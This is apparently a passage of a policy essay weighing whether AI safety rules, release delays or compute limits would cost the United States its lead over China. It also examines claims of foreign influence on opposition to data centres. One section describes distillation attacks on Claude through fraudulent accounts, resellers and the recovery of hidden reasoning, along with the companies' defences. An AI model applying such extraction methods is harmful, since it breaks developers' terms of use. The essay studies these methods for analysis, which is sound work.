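If a company had 1,000 Chinese-born employees and three were thieves, dismissing all of them would cost it 997 honest workers and still miss every thief born elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever thieves are rare. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped Ding, who moved to the United States in 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, but it would also have excluded every honest engineer with the same history.

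The United States has tried something close to blanket suspicion. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. The department charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. It ended the programme in February 2022, after complaints that the initiative had created a perception of bias. In a 2023 survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, Yu Xie and colleagues found that fear was leading many to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants.

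Chinese-born employees may face a particular risk, since Beijing can pressure relatives who still live in China. When a company decides who may see its most valuable secrets, it can ask about this risk, as governments do for security clearances, and apply the same checks to everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and he proposes to vet and monitor them closely, wherever they were born.

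## Whether rules or pacing would cost the United States its lead

China could erase the American lead in AI through theft, and accelerationists fear that American rules would also let it catch up. They rarely specify which rules. A law that makes developers publish their safety tests, a review that holds back a finished model, a limit on training and a ban on new data centres would all burden American companies, but to very different degrees. The effect of each on the lead depends on how large the lead is and on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

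### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary with the tests used. Before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can train on public questions, perhaps without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

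In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a turning point. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that a joint American and British government assessment put the same model about six months behind in hacking ability. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington had restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and American companies had made distillation harder.

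Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China in AI at a record-low 6 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, so it is little help in deciding how long the United States could wait without losing its lead.

These estimates compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore adds two months to Epoch's figure, which is the writer's own guess at the difference, and puts the gap between each country's best models, released or not, at about nine months. The gap between released models matters most for customers and for criminals looking for tools, while the gap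 between internal models matters more for which country first has AI that can do AI research.

Neither gap predicts how long Chinese companies will take to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a Chinese model may match an American one from seven months ago, but Chinese companies could need more or less than seven months to match today's best American model.

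### What China gains by following

The ChinaTalk writer asked what would happen to Chinese AI if American progress slowed. The writer thinks Chinese AI companies save effort by following American ones closely, as cyclists do when drafting behind a leader. Distillation is the best-known method of doing this. Chinese companies also read about techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and they can buy specialised training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale.

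To measure this advantage, the writer uses an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with more compute in the past, that advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead. The observed lead is only about seven months, and the Institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the gap, half the expected lead.

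The figures assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to a little over three months per doubling. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or half the lead. The same scale gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose under any rule that reduces American compute.

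Each step in the estimate has weaknesses. Past trends may not hold, and a ratio for whole industries hides large differences between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, while larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba have more compute than those two. Chinese companies may also use their chips more efficiently, though the ChinaTalk writer doubts this because companies with more compute can run more experiments.

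The distillation figure is the weakest. The Institute based it on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's work with R1. In one, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But a small model learning mathematics from its own maker's larger one is a poor guide to how much a frontier developer gains from copying a rival. Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives a number close to the observed gap, but this is only mild confirmation, since any other help Chinese companies had would leave less for distillation to explain.

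Other experts disagree about the size of the effect. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute's view. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories also innovate. War on the Rocks calls any precise estimate a complex exercise. The ChinaTalk writer suspects that the 6.5-month estimate is too low because distillation is the only kind of drafting it counts.

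Some hawks' claims about distillation weaken the argument that pacing would cost the United States its lead. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency alleged that distillation was "the core" of Chinese companies' strategy and not just a supplement, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. If so, slowing the American frontier should also slow China. Moonshot, however, says its gains with Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture. If Chinese companies depend that little on American models, they could keep advancing while America paused, and the accelerationists would have a better case.

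### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three companies of using fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models on an industrial scale. It has since made two larger accusations.

| Disclosed | Companies accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
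| Mid-2026, in a letter to senators | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June |
| September 2026 | Five Chinese companies | Over 180 million messages in five months |

In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, more than five times the figure in the letter that Tom's Hardware reported. Outsiders can't check these numbers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the accusations as political. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses its own models, but objects to others breaking its terms of service to copy Claude.

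MiniMax was collecting answers about coding when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, Chinese companies value the newest American model much more than the one before it, and delaying its release would withhold the model they want most.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot suspicious accounts. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models recognise and refuse. It says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, and that the measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent.

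These results may not last, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Even when a coding model's reasoning is hidden, customers can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those actions. The ChinaTalk writer thinks coding is where China has copied most and where its models come closest to American ones.

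### Reporting and audit laws

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates what reporting laws would cost. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal. These would mainly require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, report dangerous results to the government and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

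He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, and puts their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work, or 0.1 percent of the $25 billion that he takes as the lowest likely cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him the full cost, including delay and complexity, would be closer to 1 percent of the training cost. He adds another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 percent going to safety, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one 9.8 times as large.

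On the Institute for Progress's scale, a 2 percent rise in training costs would shorten the lead by about three days. Chip sales matter far more. Alexander, writing before Washington approved H200 sales, cited an Institute projection that unrestricted sales of advanced chips would cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. That would shorten the lead by more than seven months on the same scale.

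Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, agrees with Alexander about export controls and most of his other points, but rejects his conclusion. Krishnan thinks testing causes friction that its direct cost doesn't include. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, and he says it slows the business by much more than that 2.5 percent share. He worries that talented young researchers would avoid companies with heavy compliance work. He also expects rules to accumulate, as he says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 11 September 2001.

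Krishnan is unsure what the proposed rules would achieve. Companies would have to test for many things that nobody measures well, such as how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already do. He would accept specific rules with visible benefits, and thinks most current proposals do not yet do serious harm. He sketched several possible futures and concluded that Alexander's argument holds in only some of them. If AI starts to improve itself during a close race, even a small delay could matter a great deal. If progress is gradual, the important question is whether rules slow businesses that use AI.

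Krishnan doesn't measure the friction at Facebook, and a large legal department is better evidence of legal work than of lost speed. His argument is stronger if rules slow research as well as making it more expensive. An extra cost of 20 percent, ten times Alexander's figure, would shorten the lead once, by less than a month. A rule that made American research 10 percent slower would shorten the lead by over a month every year, and would use up a seven-month lead in about six years if nothing else changed. Nobody has yet published a good measurement of whether reporting laws slow research.

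Alexander adds that the laws might even help America, since SB 53's disclosure rule draws attention to theft and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. But he thinks rules on the use of AI could slow its spread through the economy, which is where China hopes to win. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination.

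### Testing that delays release

A mandatory safety review would hold back finished models while companies kept training new ones. The voluntary reviews under President Trump's June order last at most 30 days, so a six-month review would be a large change. Its effect on the U.S. lead depends on how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones.

Chinese models now match American releases from about seven months earlier. If every American release came six months later and Chinese progress continued unchanged, the gap between released models would shrink to one month, which is what accelerationists fear. But Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new American models to learn from. If six months of their progress depends on learning from those models, the delay could set them back by six months and return the gap to seven. If only two months depends on it,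 the delay could set them back by at most two months, for a gap of three.

The gap between internal models would not shrink in either case, because American companies would keep improving their unreleased models. The table starts from the ChinaTalk writer's nine-month estimate of that gap. All figures are in months.

| What China gains by following | Released gap now | Released gap after the delay | Internal gap now | Internal gap after the delay |
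|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

These figures are best-case estimates of a delay's effect. Chinese companies would still have older American models to study, and spies or departing employees could bring them ideas at any time. Holding models back would also reduce American companies' revenue and what they learn from users, which might slow their next models a little.

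The new defences against distillation complicate the calculation. If they worked perfectly and distillation was worth 6.5 months to China, the gap between released models would grow to about 13.5 months without any delay. A six-month delay would then reduce it to 7.5 months, because China would already have lost the benefit of distillation. Supporters of pacing therefore can't count the same months as a gain from both stopping distillation and withholding models. But they can point out that America would still be about as far ahead as it is now.

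American companies could still lose customers because of a delay. The day after the June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, which cost less than a tenth as much. American companies that wanted a capable model had an obvious reason to try it.

Chinese companies might struggle to take much of this business themselves. DeepSeek admits that it lacks the chips to serve its V4 Pro model to most customers, according to CFR, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The chip shortage only partly protects American AI developers, because American cloud companies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips. A long delay could therefore spread Chinese models even if the companies that made them earned little from it.

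### Limits on compute or on AI-run research

Pacing in the strict sense would slow the development of the models themselves, for example by limiting how much compute companies may use for training. On the Institute's scale, cutting compute by a quarter would set American companies back a little over a month, and cutting it by half would set them back just over three. A cut of about three-quarters would erase the 6.5-month lead that remains after distillation. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The ChinaTalk writer concludes that such limits would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

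The lead could grow for other reasons in the meantime. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some overseas data centres to get permission before supplying large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and that smuggled chips provide a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. On the same scale, losing remote access would set China back by over a month, and losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back by nearly three months.

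Some companies would suffer far more than that average. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late. Chan told VOA that limits on rented compute mostly affect the large training runs behind flagship models, while defences against distillation affect the smaller updates between them sooner. If both measures keep working, America will have more room to slow down than the figures for 2025 suggest.

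The effect of limits on AI-run research is harder to estimate, because the Institute's scale measures the effect of more chips, not of faster research methods. If automated research doubled the speed of progress and only China used it, Chinese companies would make two months' progress every month and erase a nine-month gap in nine months. They may try this soon, since MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, warns that each American model Chinese companies distil leaves them with lasting gains just as AI begins to speed up research.

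The critics' argument is strongest here, but the example assumes that America gives up automated research permanently and that China can fully use it. Automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and China has far fewer chips than America. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", expects the American advantage in chips to decide the race if AI takes off within a few years, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if takeoff came in the 2030s. A temporary American limit might therefore be tolerable now and much riskier later. Of the proposed measures, it would also most need Chinese agreement, and inspectors would find it hard to tell from outside whether people or AI systems had designed an experiment.

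### A ban on new data centres

Under the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, how much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how fast China could build up its own computing power. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If American capacity stood still, each doubling of Chinese capacity would shorten that lead by about three months, and two doublings would remove most of it.

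China could not double its compute quickly. It generates about twice as much electricity as America, but Qian argues that it cannot turn the extra power into useful compute without advanced chips and memory. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make an advanced type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs. A ban of a few months would probably do little harm to America's lead, but one lasting several years could do a great deal.

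A national ban on data centres would also be a clumsy way to slow frontier AI. Companies short of compute could reduce safety testing before they reduce training, or build abroad, where American officials would have less control. Americans may have good local reasons to oppose a data centre, such as its electricity use, but a limit on the largest training runs could allow more time for safety work than a ban would.

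### What happened when China regulated

Matt Sheehan has pointed out that Beijing regulated AI early and that Chinese companies took off afterwards. The rules did slow them down at first. Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots reached the Chinese public only in mid-2023, partly because Beijing made companies submit their algorithms for vetting, according to Axios' *How the U.S. could squander its global AI lead* (2023). But eighteen months later DeepSeek released R1 and shook American stock markets, so vetting before release did not prevent a regulated industry from catching up quickly.

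The comparison may not hold for the United States. Chinese regulators mostly vetted what chatbots would say to the public and did not limit the compute that companies used for training, so China's experience is evidence about release reviews but offers little evidence about pacing. Enforcement may also have been gentle. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's view that China's AI rules are "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back Chinese companies in the global race.

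Chinese companies were also behind, so one waiting for approval at home could use the time to learn from American models, while a leader that waits has nobody ahead to learn from. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because copying Claude would at best narrow the gap and would make it hard to overtake. If most Chinese companies did the same, their progress would depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown would shrink the US lead more.

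Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He cites a pilot of the US government's AI risk framework, in which 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work, and a study that found that funding rose 15 percent for financial start-ups in a scheme that let them try products under a regulator's supervision. Both results are encouraging, but companies probably joined these schemes because they expected to benefit, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of mandatory rules.

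Beijing may soon provide a better comparison. In June 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi will license such a model, restrict it or let the company release it. If he licensed or restricted it, a Chinese company would have to delay releasing a model that could do serious damage, as Anthropic did, and American companies would have less to fear from delaying their own.

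## Claims of foreign and industry influence on the debate

A lasting ban on new data centres would shrink the American lead in AI, so Beijing has a reason to want one. Some Republicans and technology investors believe Beijing is already working towards a ban. They say that Chinese state media warn Americans about their electricity bills, that fake accounts spread the warning, and that an American millionaire in Shanghai funds activists who repeat it at local meetings. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor backing an American data centre, called China's role "an irrefutable fact", Fortune (2026) reported.

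The charge of Chinese influence combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that Beijing welcomes the American protests, which it could do without taking any action. The second is that it amplifies them by spreading the protesters' arguments or paying for their campaigns. The third is that it causes them, which would mean that most of the opposition would disappear without Chinese help.

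### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

Much of the case in Washington comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (May 2026), by its head of research, Sam Lyman. The paper describes three channels of influence: foreign state media, Neville Roy Singham's nonprofits and European billionaires' foundations.

State media is the best-documented channel because the outlets publish under their own names. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising American power prices, and China Daily ran a similar article in March 2026. Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four states. Lyman, like Senator McCormick, contrasts this coverage with Beijing's power subsidies for its own data centres, which Lyman says cover up to half their energy costs.

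Lyman's most serious allegations concern Singham, an American Marxist in Shanghai who sold his software consultancy for $785 million in 2017, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. He also cites a 2023 New York Times investigation, which found that groups in Singham's network shared staff and office space and often repeated Chinese government positions. CodePink, an anti-war group that Singham's wife co-founded, got about a quarter of its budget from the network. In January 2026 it criticised two Meta data centres in an article about "the new Cold War on China".

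Most of the other material Lyman cites from the network is about chips. Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, has criticised American chip restrictions since November 2021, which Lyman stresses was a year before the main controls. But the Free Beacon notes that President Trump had cut off chip supplies to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE more than a year before the institute's criticism began, so it already had an American policy to oppose.

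The billionaires' donations add little to a case against Beijing, because the donors are mainly Swiss and British. Lyman says that foreign-linked foundations have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, but that total covers many causes. He cites a separate count of $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups that oppose data centres, which would be about 2 percent of the $2 billion. More than 230 organisations signed a December 2025 letter demanding a national moratorium, and he names six of them that have Swiss or British funding. He tries to link one British donor's foundation to China through its grants for making China's overseas building programme greener, but that money went to groups working on Chinese projects and did not come from China.

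Lyman built his case from public records: tax filings, foundations' grant lists, congressional letters, press investigations and an Indian police document. But he sometimes claims more than they support. In 2024 the Delhi police alleged in a chargesheet that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. In his conclusion, Lyman wrote that payments to an Indian network had been "judicially identified" as Chinese government money, but a chargesheet contains police accusations that a court has not yet judged.

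The institute also has a stake in the outcome, since it has campaigned for two years for more American computing infrastructure. Lyman used to write speeches for Treasury Secretary Bessent, and before that ran public policy at Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. He discloses both jobs, calls local worries about water and electricity legitimate, and leaves it to investigators to decide whether the three channels are coordinated.

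### The requests for an investigation

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, suggested in March 2026 that China may be behind negative sentiment about data centres in the US, but said he was not sure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S* (2026). By 4 June he and two colleagues had written to the FBI and the White House's science advisers about evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns. Gizmodo reported that they asked for a briefing by 18 June, and it is unclear whether they got one. Their letter also cited a report by Power The Future, an advocacy group, about the environmental organisations and rich donors behind the data-centre protests.

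Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation on 10 June. Cotton (2026) cited only Lyman's report and the New York Times article. He wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the network's ultimate funder, again presenting the Delhi police's allegation as a finding. Six House Republicans sent the department a similar request in July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

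A criminal investigation did become public, but it may not answer the senators' and representatives' question. Fox News reported on 29 June that a grand jury in Manhattan had issued subpoenas over alleged financial crimes by Singham. *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funking* (Nomani, 2026) relied on unnamed sources and described the case as part of a wider crackdown on nonprofit fraud. Vazquez (2026), a conservative blogger, says in *Communist Elite Neville Roy Singham Investigated for Foreign Agent and Tax Violations* that the investigation also covers breaches of the law on foreign agents. A conviction for acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's influence than a fraud conviction, because prosecutors would have to prove that he acted at the government's request or under its direction. Singham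 denies working at the Communist Party's direction, according to The Washington Times (2026), and there were no known charges against him by mid-November.

### The accounts that OpenAI and X found

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity comes from American technology companies. In June OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls one of them the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. They posted the results on X with links to real news reports.

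OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments among its clients. Data centres were one of several assignments, and the operators also used the same accounts to request insults against Chinese dissidents abroad. The other group of accounts produced cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked this group to a network on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

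OpenAI put the campaigns in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence operations spread, because they stayed on one platform and most posts drew little or no response. The company did not say how many accounts or posts it had found.

According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X reported in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy in a potentially manipulative way. That is about one in a thousand, which suggests that data centres were a minor subject for the network.

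OpenAI and X both have an interest in the subject. OpenAI needs data centres, calls them a foundation of American technological leadership in the same report, and was a target of the campaign. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI business also builds data centres. Outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts, so they have to trust OpenAI's judgement about who ran them. OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is easier to believe, because a company that wanted to blame China for the protests would rather have reported that it succeeded. But OpenAI also benefits from appearing to have caught the operation early.

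### Which of the three claims the evidence supports

The Chinese government almost certainly welcomes the protests. Its state media publicise complaints about American data centres, and it would gain from a long delay. Some Chinese operators, probably paid by local governments, have also used covert accounts to try to amplify the complaints, with hardly any success.

Promotion by Singham's allies may have mattered more. Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition in June 2025 against a $5 billion data centre in Landover, Maryland. According to RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), the petition had 180 signatures before the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party, promoted it in a video, and it later passed 20,000. McCollum said the video helped her reach more people and that she had received no money from groups connected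 to China. In July 2026 the county paused certain data centre applications for two years.

The party helped her campaign, but its connection to Beijing is indirect. It does not disclose its funding. Its co-founder hosts a podcast at a news outlet that Singham funds, and its last presidential candidate co-founded another of his nonprofits. Even if Singham's money reached the party, that would not show that Chinese officials wanted it spent on opposing data centres, and American Marxists have their own reasons to oppose large technology companies.

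The evidence does not support the claim that China caused the opposition. McCollum had started her petition before the party got involved. The Bitcoin Policy Institute later counted 21 campaigns involving the party across 14 states, but Lyman's May report had already counted at least 54 local moratoriums. Even if each of those campaigns had produced a moratorium, most moratoriums would have passed without the party. The opposition is also not mainly on the left. TechRadar reports that Republicans head 55 percent of it, and E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reports that Guthrie has faced pressure over data centres in his own district.

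Support for new data centres in Virginia fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. The number of data centres already in the state explains the drop better than a few hundred fake accounts could. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched that foreigners had started the opposition, and that Chinese media were more likely exploiting existing divisions.

### The missing link to AI safety groups

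Nearly all this evidence concerns protests against data centres, although Lyman opens his report with AI safety. The groups he names as recipients of foreign money work mainly on climate, finance and opposition to war. None is known for work on the extreme risks discussed at IDAIS or in the government talks. Two American organisations, the AI Now Institute and MediaJustice, wrote the guides that local campaigners use. Lyman calls the intellectual side of the movement domestic.

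Singham's groups also disagree with many safety advocates. Tricontinental opposes chip export controls, which Anthropic and several safety organisations support. In March 2026 another outlet in the network, Peoples Dispatch, criticised Anthropic's Claude in an article about the war on Iran. If Beijing were directing the network, it would be using it to criticise one of the companies that warn most about AI risk.

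Lyman links Chinese influence to safety advocates mainly through Senator Sanders's April panel. He writes that Xue Lan, one of the two Chinese guests, used the panel to repeat criticism of chip controls he had made on Chinese television "two months" earlier. The interview took place fourteen months before the panel, and Xue did not mention the controls at the panel. Lyman is right that both guests had often appeared in Chinese state media, but his evidence that they used the panel to campaign for Beijing's chip policy is wrong.

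### The industry's own campaign

American companies have spent much larger documented sums on the opposite message, that regulating AI helps China. Meta has put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Transformer reported that in 2026 the project's chief executive accused Chinese propagandists of a coordinated push against data centres. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, the California safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million and opposes policies it says would help China gain AI superiority.

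Warnings that regulation would make America fall behind China predate the current AI boom. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg gave the Senate this warning about limits on technologies such as facial recognition. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told the publication Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching "the word China" to it.

In the spring of 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to an industry-backed political fund, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the group encouraged them to mention risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. Days after WIRED's story, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman"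 for people who oppose slowing down.

The three claims also apply to the industry. Companies that dislike regulation benefit from fear of China and have paid to amplify it, but they did not create it. American defence officials took notice when Beijing published its AI plan in 2017, and fear of China later led to chip controls that Nvidia fought. Transformer accepts that some people who describe a race sincerely believe in it. Transformer has its own interest in the debate because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

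The two campaigns differ in some ways. American companies are allowed to lobby their own government, and voters can often find out when they do. A Chinese contractor who pretends to be an American mother worried about her electricity bill deceives people about something they would want to know. Paying influencers without telling their viewers is a milder form of the same deception.

### Why a funder's motive does not settle the argument

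Funders can decide which arguments people hear without affecting whether those arguments are true. Whether data centres raise a family's electricity bill depends on how much new equipment the power company must build and who pays for it. Regulators can check this in the company's accounts, regardless of who makes the claim. *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who says that American utilities spread such costs across all their customers. Beijing's interest in publicising his explanation does not make it wrong. Likewise, a long moratorium may help China catch up, even though Meta and Andreessen Horowitz profit from the fear that it would.

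A speaker's motive matters more when readers must take the speaker's word. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which accounts it banned, and readers of Lyman's summaries have to trust him unless they look up the documents. In such cases, a source with a stake in the debate deserves less trust, but it deserves more when it reports something that hurts its own interests. Motive can also suggest what a speaker may have left out. For example, Chinese outlets that warn Americans about power prices have little reason to say much about Beijing's subsidies for its own data centres.

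Money can also make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Someone who watches fifty videos about the Chinese threat may think fifty people reached the same conclusion, when one group paid for them all. Lyman wants Congress to make advocacy groups disclose their foreign funding. That would help people judge Singham's network, but it would not reveal the American donors behind a group such as Build American AI.
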